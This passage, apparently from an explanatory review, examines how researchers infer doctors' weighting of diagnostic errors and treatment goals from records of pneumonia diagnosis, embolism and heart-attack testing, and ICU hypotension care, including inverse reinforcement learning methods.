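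Preferences are harder to recover, because they depend on the slope of the curve at the radiologist's chosen point. The researchers estimated that 5,100 of every 100,000 at-risk patients have pneumonia. If diagnosing slightly more readily would raise the false positive rate by one percentage point and the true positive rate by 2.77 points, it would add 949 unnecessary diagnoses and catch about 141 more cases per 100,000 patients. A radiologist who regards this as an even trade treats one miss as equal to about 6.7 unnecessary diagnoses. A steeper slope would imply a lower ratio, because the radiologist would catch more cases for each unnecessary diagnosis.

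But each radiologist provides only one pair of rates, and a single point isn't enough to determine a curve's slope. The researchers therefore had to assume a shape for the curves to calculate an error-cost ratio.

### A model of signal, skill and threshold

They assumed that each patient has an underlying severity that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that pneumonia is present when severity is more than 1.635 standard deviations above average, which is true of 5.1% of at-risk patients. The radiologist forms only an impression of the severity, called a signal. The correlation between the signal and the severity, α, measures skill. At α = 1 the radiologist sees the severity exactly, and at α = 0 the X-ray is no help.

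The radiologist diagnoses every patient whose signal exceeds a cutoff, and chooses the cutoff that minimises the number of false positives plus β times the number of false negatives, where β is the error-cost ratio. The best cutoff is

τ = [1.635 − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))] / α,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A patient exactly at this cutoff has a 1/(1 + β) chance of pneumonia, which is the decision threshold from the first section. The cutoff on the signal varies with skill, but radiologists with the same β all have the same threshold for the probability of disease.

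Each combination of skill and cutoff produces a different pair of diagnosis and miss rates, so the researchers could infer a radiologist's skill and cutoff from the observed pair and then calculate β with the formula. Half the radiologists had read about 500 X-rays or fewer, so their individual rates are noisy. To reduce the noise in the individual estimates, the researchers also assumed a distribution of skill and preference across all radiologists.

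| | 10th percentile | Mean | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill (correlation of signal with severity) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Error-cost ratio | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |
| Implied decision threshold | 15% | 13% | 11% |

On average, the radiologists behaved as if one missed pneumonia were as bad as 6.71 unnecessary diagnoses, which implies diagnosing pneumonia once the risk reaches about 13%. This weighting varied much less among them than one might expect from their diagnosis rates.

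Chan and colleagues simulated giving every radiologist average skill while leaving their preferences unchanged. The spread in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the spread in miss rates by 78%. *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the published paper, reports that giving everyone the same preferences instead reduced the spread in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. The reductions need not add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate simulation and measures a change in standard deviation. A patient's chance of being sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia thus depended on the radiologist's skill at reading X-rays, and hardly at all on how the radiologist weighed the errors compared with colleagues.

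The more skilled radiologists tended to be older and to specialise more in chest X-rays. They spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, so the model's estimates of skill may partly reflect effort. The rank of their medical school made little difference.

### Why a less accurate reader should diagnose more

The table below shows the formula's results for two hypothetical radiologists who both have the average ratio of 6.71, one at the 90th percentile of skill and the other at the 10th. The figures are per 10,000 at-risk patients, of whom 510 have pneumonia. The last row shows the results if a hospital requires the less accurate radiologist to diagnose pneumonia in no more patients than the more accurate one does.

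| | Diagnosed | Missed | Diagnosed unnecessarily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate reader | 935 | 50 | 475 |
| Less accurate reader | 1,180 | 155 | 825 |
| Less accurate reader, held to 935 diagnoses | 935 | 190 | 615 |

The less accurate reader diagnoses more patients and still misses three times as many cases, although both readers have the same values. A fairly clear X-ray reassures the accurate reader, but the other may still be unsure enough to put the risk of pneumonia above 13%, so the extra diagnoses are a sensible precaution.

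Forcing the less accurate reader to diagnose fewer patients avoids 210 unnecessary diagnoses but adds 35 misses. Each miss is as bad as 6.71 unnecessary diagnoses, so the 35 misses are as bad as 235, and the uniform rate does slightly more harm than good. A uniform risk threshold would not have this problem. If a guideline required both readers to diagnose pneumonia at a risk of 13% or more, and both judged risk accurately given what they could see, they would still diagnose different numbers of patients.

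The relationship reverses at very low skill. A radiologist who learned nothing from X-rays would put every at-risk patient's chance of pneumonia at 5.1%, below the 13% threshold, and so would diagnose nobody. (The unskilled doctor in the first section treated everyone because the chance of disease there was above the threshold.) With a ratio of 6.71, the formula gives a turning point at a skill of about 0.72. Most of the radiologists were above that, in the range where less skill means more diagnoses.

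Chan and colleagues also simulated policies for the whole group, judging the results by the average radiologist's own ratio. They measured how much of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis each policy closed. The best uniform diagnosis rate widened the gap by 0.2%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so its effect is indistinguishable from zero. The simulation is therefore good evidence that uniform rates would achieve little, but weak evidence that they would do harm. Letting the cutoff vary with skill closed only 0.4% of the gap.

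Policies that improved skill did much better. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile closed 5.9% of the gap, and combining the signals of two radiologists for each X-ray closed about 35%. The 35% is an upper limit because it assumes that the two make independent mistakes, and colleagues at the same hospital may well be misled by the same things. The ranking of policies also depends on whose ratio is used to judge them. If society's ratio were far from the radiologists' own, imposing a threshold could do more good than training.

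When less skilled readers diagnose more often, they may still differ from the others in their values. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) studied six people who used ultrasound to classify growths in a salivary gland. The two least accurate were also the readiest to call a growth malignant. The study measured each examiner's cutoff for calling a growth malignant relative to the midpoint between the typical impression of a benign growth and that of a malignant one. In the standard version of this analysis, examiners with the same values and accurate beliefs should all have cutoffs on the same side of the midpoint, whatever their skill. Four had cutoffs on the side that favors calling a growth benign, and the two least accurate had cutoffs on the other side. With only six people, this was quite possibly chance. If it wasn't, those two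 either minded a missed cancer more or thought that cancer was more common.

### How firm the ratio is

The range from 5.60 to 7.91 describes differences between radiologists and is not a margin of error. The mean ratio has a standard error of 1.69, so its approximate 95% confidence interval is 3.4 to 10.0, which corresponds to an average threshold between 9% and 23%.

Changing the sample can move the estimate further than that. In the 44 stations with the best evidence of random assignment, the mean ratio was 13.0, which implies a threshold of about 7%. Chan and colleagues describe their main findings as qualitatively unchanged across such checks. That is fair for the positive slope and the importance of skill, but the ratio almost doubled. The estimate from the 44 stations is too imprecise to show that the true ratio is higher, but it suggests that 6.71 is a rough figure.

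The assumed bell curves also matter because they supply the slope that the data lack. Without them, Chan and colleagues could say only that between 1.5% and 7.3% of at-risk patients had pneumonia. A group of patients must contain at least the cases that the radiologists missed, and at most those cases plus everyone they diagnosed. At the model's estimate of 5.1%, about 60% of diagnoses were unnecessary. The share would be 95% at the lower bound and 40% at the upper bound. In the May 2021 abstract, Chan and colleagues wrote that skill and preference may be identifiable in such settings. By September they had weakened this to "partially identified".

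The model also reduces skill to a single number, which rules out one radiologist being better at recognising obvious pneumonia and another at dismissing harmless shadows. The researchers acknowledge that such pairs may have no ranking, but the model leaves them out.

A patient whose pneumonia was missed would count as correctly undiagnosed if they then went to a hospital outside the veterans' system or died at home. When the researchers looked only at veterans who got most of their care within the system, the slope rose to 0.36 and the mean ratio barely changed, at 6.77. When they counted misses only among patients who were likely to need admission, and who would therefore be under observation, the slope fell to 0.20 and the ratio rose to 9.7. Patients who never returned do not seem to explain the central finding.

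Pneumonia that developed after the X-ray is a bigger concern for the ratio. About 3.3% of at-risk patients returned with a diagnosis, but only 1.0% count as misses after the correction. The model treats the other roughly 70% of return diagnoses as disease that was not visible at the first visit, and it assumes the same rate of such cases for every radiologist. Nearly a fifth of the radiologists had so few return diagnoses that the correction would have given them a negative number of misses, though chance in small caseloads probably accounts for some of these. The positive slope does not depend on the correction. If some of the return diagnoses are pneumonia that developed after the X-ray, the range of slopes that equally skilled radiologists could produce becomes even narrower.

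Differences in skill can look like differences in values because some missed pneumonias are worse than others. Chan and colleagues show that if misses are worse in more severe cases, the ratio inferred from a radiologist's cutoff falls as skill rises, even when all radiologists have the same values. A less accurate radiologist's borderline patients include more seriously ill people, so missing one of them is worse on average. In the main estimates, less skilled radiologists appeared more averse to misses, with a correlation of −0.31 between skill and the ratio. A version of the model that estimated this relationship directly gave a correlation of only −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

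Mistaken beliefs could also explain differences in the ratio. The model assumes that radiologists know how common pneumonia is and how good they are at reading X-rays. In an alternative version, the researchers set everyone's ratio to 6.71 and calculated how skilled each radiologist would have to believe they were to choose their cutoff. The best readers' implied beliefs were close to the truth, while weaker readers tended to overrate themselves. A minority had cutoffs too low for any belief about their own skill to explain, but for the rest, overconfidence fit the data as well as a difference in values did.

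A mistake that all the radiologists shared would change the average itself. If they judged every risk to be twice its true size, like the doctor in the first section, the ratio would be 2.9 instead of 6.7. Stated probabilities like those Eisenberg and Hershey collected would help to show whether the radiologists shared such a mistake, but Chan and colleagues had only the diagnoses and what happened afterwards.

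The ratio also reflects the decisions of the emergency physician, who makes the diagnosis after reading the radiologist's report or discussing it. Random assignment shows how much the result changes when a different radiologist reads the X-ray, but the average still includes the physicians' caution. A vague report counts as low skill in the model, even if the radiologist saw the pneumonia clearly. Chan and colleagues also include both outside incentives and personal values in "preferences", so a radiologist who worries about blame for a missed case would look the same as one who worries about the patient.

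## Emergency doctors testing for blood clots and heart attacks

Emergency doctors decide under uncertainty when they order a test, and two research teams have used test results to study those decisions. Here, acting means ordering a test, so a false positive is a test on a patient without the feared condition, and a false negative is a failure to test a patient who has it. Scans can also be wrong, and "false alarm" here means a scan that shows a clot when there is none.

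### Each doctor's threshold for a scan

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot, usually from a vein, lodges in an artery of the lung. It can kill within hours, but its symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, have many other causes. The researchers used a 20% sample of claims from 2000 to 2009 to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, covering 1.9 million emergency visits and more than 6,600 doctors. The doctors ordered a scan for 3.8% of patients, and 6.9% of the scans were positive. The researchers inferred that a scan was positive if the patient was admitted to hospital with a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism within a day.

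The 10% of doctors who tested least scanned 1.7% of their patients, and the 10% who tested most scanned 8.2%. A smaller share of the heavy testers' scans found clots, which suggests that they were scanning people at lower risk. Patients weren't assigned at random, so the heavy testers might have had sicker patients, but then a larger share of their scans should have found clots.

A doctor's threshold for scanning is the yield, or share of scans that are positive, among marginal patients, whom the doctor was only just willing to scan. A doctor who scans every patient with at least a 5% chance of a positive result will also scan some with a 30% chance, so the doctor's average yield will be well above the 5% threshold. To find the marginal patients, Abaluck and colleagues estimated how likely each patient was to get a scan, given the doctor and the patient's age, race, sex and medical history,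 then took the scanned patients in the lowest tenth of this likelihood. The doctor presumably saw something in these patients, not recorded in the claims, that was just enough to justify a scan.

Many doctors had no marginal patients in the sample. The researchers worked out these doctors' thresholds from their other scans, using the relationship between likelihood and yield across the whole sample. After a correction for small caseloads, the average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Leaving out some patient characteristics raised the average to as much as 6.6%, probably because the marginal patients became harder to identify.

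Doctors' thresholds were 0.7 points higher for every ten years since medical school. Doctors in regions with 10% higher medical spending had thresholds 0.4 points lower. Limits on malpractice damages had no consistent relationship with thresholds, so fear of lawsuits does not obviously explain the differences.

Abaluck and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a doctor who is willing to scan at low risk from one who wrongly thinks all the patients are at high risk. Currie, MacLeod and Musen's (2025) review of the field, *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, adds that diagnostic skill also shifts a doctor's threshold, as with the radiologists. But when Abaluck's team let the quality of doctors' unrecorded information vary, the spread of thresholds did not shrink.

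### Turning a threshold into the value of a detected clot

A threshold of 5.6% does not show how much a doctor cares about finding a clot until someone specifies what a scan costs and what treatment achieves. Abaluck and colleagues used these figures:

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Chance that a scan detects a real clot (s) | 83% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a patient without a clot (f) | 4% |
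| Cost of a scan | $300 |
| Cost of treatment after a positive scan | $2,800 |
| Medical harm of treatment, mainly bleeding | $1,700 |
| Benefit of treating a real clot (B) | $25,000 |

The last figure assumes that treatment prevents a 2.5% risk of death and that a life is worth $1 million.

Let q be the probability that a patient's scan will be positive. Some of that probability comes from false alarms, so the patient's chance of having a clot is (q − f)/(s − f), and the chance that the scan finds a real one is s times that. Every positive scan leads to treatment, whether or not the clot is real, at a combined cost of $4,500. The expected net benefit of a scan is therefore

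B × s(q − f)/(s − f) − 4,500q − 300.

This is zero when

q = [300 + B × sf/(s − f)] / [B × s/(s − f) − 4,500].

If B is $25,000, the numerator is 300 + 1,051 = 1,351 and the denominator is 26,266 − 4,500 = 21,766. The threshold is therefore 6.2%, which Abaluck's team considers best for society. By that standard, 84% of the doctors scanned too readily.

Inverse decision theory starts with the doctor's threshold and solves for B. A threshold of 5.6% gives a B of about $32,800. The 5.6% is the chance of a positive scan, which corresponds to a 2.0% chance of a real clot after excluding false alarms. The implied error-cost ratio is 48.

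Both results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate, for which the researchers knew of only one study:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Best threshold if B is $25,000 | Doctors below it | B implied by a 5.6% threshold | Error-cost ratio implied by a 5.6% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.5% | 10% | $9,900 | 14 |
| 3% | 5.0% | 67% | $20,500 | 30 |
| 4% | 6.2% | 84% | $32,800 | 48 |

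The doctor's behaviour is the same in every row. A researcher who believes scans never give false alarms would conclude that the doctor undervalues detecting a clot, while one who believes the false-alarm rate is 4% would conclude that the doctor overvalues it.

When the threshold is close to the false-alarm rate, small differences in it also change the implied B a lot. A threshold of 5% implies a B of $50,000, twice the researchers' figure, and they estimate that more than half the doctors had thresholds below 5%. Those doctors may have put an unusually high value on finding clots. They may also have ignored false alarms or the cost of treatment, and Abaluck and colleagues note that either could account for much of the apparent overtesting.

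The best threshold also depends on the value placed on a life, although the paper seems to overstate how much. It reports that halving this value to $500,000 would raise the threshold to 14.3%, but its formula and listed figures give 8.7%.

### The wrong threshold or the wrong patients

If doctors judged risk correctly and applied one threshold each, groups with higher yields would also get more scans, other things being equal. The Medicare records often show something else:

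| Patient's history | Scanned, with and without this history | Positive scans, with and without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital visit in the past 30 days | 4.7%, 3.8% | 19.8%, 6.6% |
| Earlier pulmonary embolism | 7.3%, 3.8% | 18.8%, 6.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7%, 3.8% | 10.2%, 6.8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.7%, 3.6% | 5.2%, 7.4% |

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, causes breathlessness like that of an embolism, and this similarity seems to have influenced doctors' decisions. Doctors gave too little weight to cancer and previous clots, even though both are on a widely used checklist for embolism. They also scanned Black patients less often than others (3.1% against 3.9%), although their scans were more often positive (8.5% against 6.8%).

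After accounting for patients' other characteristics, Abaluck and colleagues calculated that doctors acted as if they underestimated the risk after a recent hospital visit by 10.7 percentage points. Across all patients, the average error, whether too high or too low, was 2.3 points.

The researchers then simulated two reforms. If doctors raised every threshold below 6.2% to that level, the number of scans in the sample would fall from 71,314 to 35,140, for a net gain of $8.1 million. If they kept their thresholds but weighed the risk factors correctly, the number of scans would rise to 81,410 and the number of positive results from 5,019 to 7,526, for a gain of $35.9 million. Testing the wrong patients was more than four times as costly as testing too many. When the researchers estimate the weights on half of the data and apply them to the other half, the gain from correct weighting is about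 $28 million, still over three times the gain from raising the thresholds.

The difference arises partly because an unnecessary scan wastes a few hundred dollars and may lead to needless treatment, while a missed clot can kill. But the $8.1 million covers only doctors whose thresholds were too low. The researchers left out losses from thresholds that were too high because the estimate depended strongly on the assumed distribution of thresholds, and even a few doctors who were very reluctant to test could cause large losses. So the comparison is only between poor targeting and overtesting, and the full cost of wrong thresholds may be larger.

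Doctors could have had good reasons for some of these choices. For example, finding a clot may do less for a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease, one of the conditions to which doctors appeared to give too little weight. But doctors also seemed to test younger patients too little, and that explanation does not work for them because they have the most years to gain.

A harder problem is that insurance claims do not record the symptoms that brought someone to hospital. If people who have recently been in hospital often come back for unrelated reasons, doctors may already be scanning everyone in this group with suspicious symptoms, and the rest may be at low risk. The model rules this out by assuming that unrecorded signs of risk have the same distribution in every group of patients. Checking that assumption requires evidence on what happened to the patients doctors did not test.

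### Too many tests and too few

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for that evidence in tests for heart attack, meaning here a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015, leaving out patients who were 80 or older or already seriously ill. Doctors tested 2.9% of patients, using either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and looks for a blockage with dye and X-rays. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, as 14.6% of those tested did.

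The researchers trained a machine-learning model on three quarters of the patients to predict which tests would be positive. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. The researchers then applied it to the remaining quarter and divided the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column of the table below shows the percentage of all patients in each risk range that doctors tested.

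| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life saved | Patients tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks like good value by the usual American standards. But 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, and the model could have identified them in advance. Doctors also left most patients in the highest-risk group untested.

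If a doctor knowingly tests patients with a 1.1% chance of a treatable blockage, the doctor's threshold is at most 1.1% and the error-cost ratio is at least 90. A doctor with that ratio should also test everyone at higher risk, yet some high-risk patients went untested. A lower ratio could explain why, but not the tests at 1.1%, so no single ratio fits both choices if the predicted risks are right. Payment for each test could lead doctors to test too many people, but not to test the lowest-risk patients instead of the highest-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore conclude that the doctors made prediction mistakes.

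### What the doctors could see

The doctors may have had private information, such as the results of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. This could justify leaving an apparently high-risk patient untested. It cannot justify the low-yield tests, because their results are known and nearly all of them were negative.

The doctors could see relevant information that the model lacked. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as the doctors had found in the same quarter of the sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. For patients with an ECG on file, they built a second model that included the recording. It predicted a lower risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested patients at highest risk.

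They therefore ignored the predicted number of blockages and followed the untested patients for 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage or blockages that doctors diagnosed late. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients but 7.5% in the highest of four risk groups, where deaths made up nearly half of the events. The true rates may be higher, because the records miss non-fatal events that other hospitals treated. Some deaths would have had other causes, though, so the 7.5% does not estimate how many of these patients had a blockage.

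Doctors might have recognised the danger but decided not to test because the patient was too frail for an invasive procedure. They would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and helps guide other treatment. Yet 19% of all patients in the top risk group had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these had an adverse event within 30 days. Among patients who had neither a test for blockage nor a blood test for heart damage, the figure was 6.6%. Both rates are well above 2%, so doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in at least some of these patients. The drop from 7.5% to 4.3% suggests that in other cases they had noticed the risk and decided against testing.

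The best check on private information comes from comparing the hospital's shifts. The nurses who first assess patients influence who later gets tested, and some teams' patients got more tests than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during 3,951 different shifts, adjusting for the hour, day and time of year. Patients' recorded characteristics were similar on high- and low-testing shifts. Across all patients, those who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better over the following year. But in the highest-risk fifth, their death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower, or roughly a third.

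This result assumes that shifts affect patients' survival only through testing, and the size of the effect is a reason for caution. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts that tested most, and 5.8% in the quarter that tested least. If that gap accounts for the whole difference in deaths, about ten extra tests prevented one death. If those tests also found blockages at the usual rate for this group, treatment would have had to save more than one in five of the people who received it. An alert team of nurses may well help patients with heart trouble in other ways, such as getting them seen sooner. The researchers reply that better care in general should also have helped lower-risk patients, but some kinds of extra attention help only seriously ill people.

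It is much less certain how many more patients doctors should have tested than whether they missed some. In the August 2021 version of the paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that the number of undertested patients was 61% of the number tested. By April 2023, they gave a range of 15.6% to 99.5%. The low figure counts only the group with a clear reduction in deaths. The high figure assumes that if testing was worthwhile for tested patients at a given predicted risk, it would also be worthwhile for untested patients at that risk. They again found both overtesting and undertesting in national Medicare data on 4.4 million visits, but those records contain no ECGs.

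### Many ratios instead of one

The argument against a single error-cost ratio applies most directly to an individual doctor. A hospital whose doctors all judged risk perfectly could still test both too many and too few people if some doctors had very low thresholds for testing and others very high ones. Comparing shifts provides some evidence against this explanation. If shifts differed only in their thresholds, those that tested less should have dropped the low-risk patients first. But testing in the lowest-testing quarter of shifts was 87% lower among the lowest-risk patients and 82% lower among the highest-risk than in the highest-testing quarter. Each shift included several doctors, so this comparison does not show that any one of them made both errors.

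A doctor's ratio might also vary between patients. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute this to a mental shortcut, because chest pain is the stereotypical sign of a heart attack. But doctors may also expect more blame for missing a heart attack in a patient with chest pain. Missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, according to Obermeyer and Mullainathan's slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. Ruling out this second explanation requires an assumption like Rambachan's, that the symptom affects the risk but not the cost of a mistake.

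Blame is a less convincing explanation for the other pattern in the doctors' choices. Among simplified versions of the risk model, one with 49 variables best predicted whom the doctors tested, but predicting who had a blockage required 224 variables. The additional variables improved the predictions of test results but had no detectable relationship with the doctors' decisions. The doctors also gave too little weight to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. There is no obvious reason a missed heart attack would matter less in a patient whose warning signs were scattered through old blood tests, so it is more plausible that the doctors misjudged the risk.

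## Treatment choices in intensive care

Intensive care doctors treat the same patient repeatedly, and each treatment changes the situation they face next. When a patient has hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), doctors can give intravenous fluids or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. An hour later they see the new blood pressure and choose again. Acting means giving either treatment. A false positive is treating a patient whose pressure would have recovered anyway, and a false negative is withholding treatment from one whose pressure stays low.

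Researchers can underestimate how heavily a doctor weighs undertreatment if they ignore her chance to choose again. Suppose she counts an unnecessary vasopressor as 1 unit of harm and each hour of untreated low pressure as 1 unit too. If she had to decide once for the next 24 hours, she should treat whenever the risk that the pressure will stay low without treatment is above 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. If she can look again in an hour, when it will be clear whether the pressure is recovering, waiting does at most 1 unit of harm and her threshold rises to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A researcher who saw her wait at a risk of 40% and assumed the decision was final would infer that she considers undertreatment at most 1.5 times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, when for the whole day the ratio is 24.

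For sequences like this, researchers infer a reward instead of a ratio. A reward assigns a number to each state a patient can be in, based on how desirable that state is, and researchers assume that doctors choose treatments to maximize the total over the stay. An early study of this kind, *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, inferred how patients valued different states of health from the timing of their living-donor liver transplants.

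### From hourly records to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the treatments doctors chose. Researchers divide each stay into short periods and record the patient's state and the doctors' action in each. They then estimate how likely each treatment is to move a patient from one state to another. Next they guess a reward, calculate which treatments would earn the highest total, and adjust the reward to bring those treatments closer to what the doctors did. They repeat this until the match stops improving, then test the result on patients they had set aside.

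No reward explains every decision, so most versions assume only that doctors are more likely to choose better treatments. A common formula makes the probability of choosing treatment a in state s proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after giving that treatment. A doctor choosing between two treatments whose expected totals differ by 1 would pick the better one 73% of the time.

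Researchers working from hospital records cannot try out each new guess on patients, as they could with a robot. If doctors almost always gave fluids to patients in a certain state, the records contain little evidence of what happens to such patients without fluids. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* states that the method needs clinical records of doctors who act close to optimally, a coherent goal behind their actions, and enough examples of their decisions.

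Many different rewards would fit even unlimited records. Adding 1 to every reward changes no decisions, as long as treatment doesn't affect the length of the stay. Nor does doubling every reward, if the doctors are also assumed to be twice as noisy. A third ambiguity matters more for inferring values. Suppose one doctor cares only about whether the patient leaves alive. Another cares about that too, but gains 5 points whenever the patient's blood pressure returns to normal and loses them when it drops again or the stay ends. Over the whole stay, these gains and losses cancel except for an amount that depends on the patient's condition on arrival. The two doctors will therefore make identical decisions, and their records cannot show whether normal blood pressure is a goal in itself or only a means to survival.

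### Goals in treating low blood pressure

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020) applied the method to 16,502 adults treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. It divided their stays into half-hour periods and sorted vasopressor and fluid doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions.

The researchers used an adversarial method. One program generated treatment courses from the current guess at the reward, and another classified courses as generated or real. The researchers adjusted the reward to make the generated courses harder to distinguish from the real ones. To simulate a patient's response to a treatment, they looked up similar patients who had received it and used what happened to one of them. They started from a policy that imitated the doctors, so that the simulations stayed close to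 treatments in the records.

Intensive care doctors told the researchers in interviews that they think of measurements in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying. The researchers therefore built the reward from low, medium and high ranges of five measurements: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) and lactate (which can rise when tissues lack oxygen). Only about 73 of the 243 possible combinations received a reward noticeably different from zero. The worst had low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate. The best had stable or high blood pressure, good urine output, and stable heart rate and lactate.

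A practising intensive care doctor then reviewed the reward and confirmed that these treatments are meant to raise blood pressure and urine output. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but he thought a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He disagreed with some of the mid-range rewards, which put creatinine ahead of blood pressure although these treatments do little to change creatinine. Those rewards also varied between runs of the program, while the extreme ones were consistent.

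This support is useful but limited. Clinicians had helped choose the five measurements, and the reviewer saw the answer before judging it, so he could find a reason for a surprising number. Few doctors would dispute that low blood pressure with little urine is bad. The reward was least reliable on the harder question of how doctors weigh one measurement against another.

The reward also fitted the doctors' choices imperfectly. The treatments it favoured matched those choices 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a more complex reward and 74% for the policy that simply imitated the doctors. The mismatches were mainly at high doses.

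The recovered reward also depends only on the patient's state, not on the drugs given. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that doctors keep vasopressor doses low to avoid harming the patient, but the reward can reflect that harm only if it shows up in one of the five measurements. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a hand-written reward that is highest at a mean pressure of 65 to 80 mmHg and subtracts points for the vasopressor dose and for high lactate. Without the upper limit on pressure, the largest dose could look best. Software that optimised the recovered reward might therefore overtreat patients, even though the doctors in the records did not.

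### Removing courses far from the consensus

If some of the recorded decisions were mistakes, a reward fitted to all of them will partly reflect those mistakes. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by fitting a reward, removing the treatment courses that departed most from it, and fitting again. They used later records from the same hospital, covering 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

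The researchers sorted the patients' conditions into 200 states for each disease. After first fitting the reward function, they compared each treatment a doctor chose with the best one under that function, and calculated how much worse the patient's next state was likely to be with the doctor's choice. They then ranked the courses of treatment by the average of these differences and, in the main analysis, discarded the worst half.

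That procedure has two weaknesses even if the first reward is right. The shortfall covers only the next state, so a treatment that makes a patient worse at first but helps later can count against the doctor. The cut-off is also a fixed percentage, so the method would discard half the courses even if every doctor had treated every patient well.

In hypotension, the second fit mostly raised the rewards of the states it changed, while in sepsis it made larger changes with no clear direction. The researchers suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, while many units have no protocol for hypotension, which leaves more room for individual judgement.

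Pruning removed similar shares of treatment courses from most patient groups, but a larger share from Hispanic patients with sepsis. The groups differed more in how much reward they stood to gain from consensus treatment. In hypotension, the gain was larger for Black patients than for White patients, for patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) than for those on Medicare, and for single people than for those who were married, divorced or widowed. In sepsis, the gain did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's introduction reports the group differences for sepsis, but its results and discussion report them for hypotension.

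The racial gap, which Bovenzi and colleagues take as a sign of unequal care, was 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 349 of the hypotension patients were Black. The gain is also measured by a reward inferred from the doctors' own choices, so it does not show that these patients would have been healthier with consensus treatment.

There is little other evidence that the discarded courses were bad. In neither disease were their patients detectably more likely to have died in hospital. The researchers reply that death is a crude measure and that low-ranked courses tended to end in worse states, but they judged those states by rewards from the same procedure. In hypotension, the relationship between rank and final state also levelled off after the bottom 20% of courses, which gives little reason to discard 50%.

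### When the minority may be right

The pruning penalizes an unusual treatment only if its likely result scores worse under the fitted reward. But that reward comes from what doctors usually did, so a better treatment that few of them use may still look like an error.

Vasopressin is a drug that doctors sometimes add to norepinephrine, the standard first-choice vasopressor, for patients with septic shock. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to start vasopressin and tested the resulting rule on records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of these patients. Under the rule, 87% would have received it, usually earlier and while their norepinephrine dose was lower. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95%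 confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This was not a randomised trial, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for withholding vasopressin from patients who were likely to die anyway. The researchers also chose a reward that included the norepinephrine dose, which may have biased the model towards recommending vasopressin, since vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine. A rule that departs so far from practice is also hard to check against records of that practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a general dilemma in which a model that imitates doctors ignores outcomes, while one that maximises estimated value tends to choose treatments that can't be verified from the records.

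Even so, the study casts doubt on whether the usual choice is right, and it shows that the usual choice varies between hospitals. Doctors gave vasopressin to nearly half the patients in the Boston records, but to 24% in a Pennsylvania hospital group and 20% in a database covering 208 hospitals. Researchers using different records could therefore disagree about which doctors had departed from the usual choice.

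### Missing facts and changing goals

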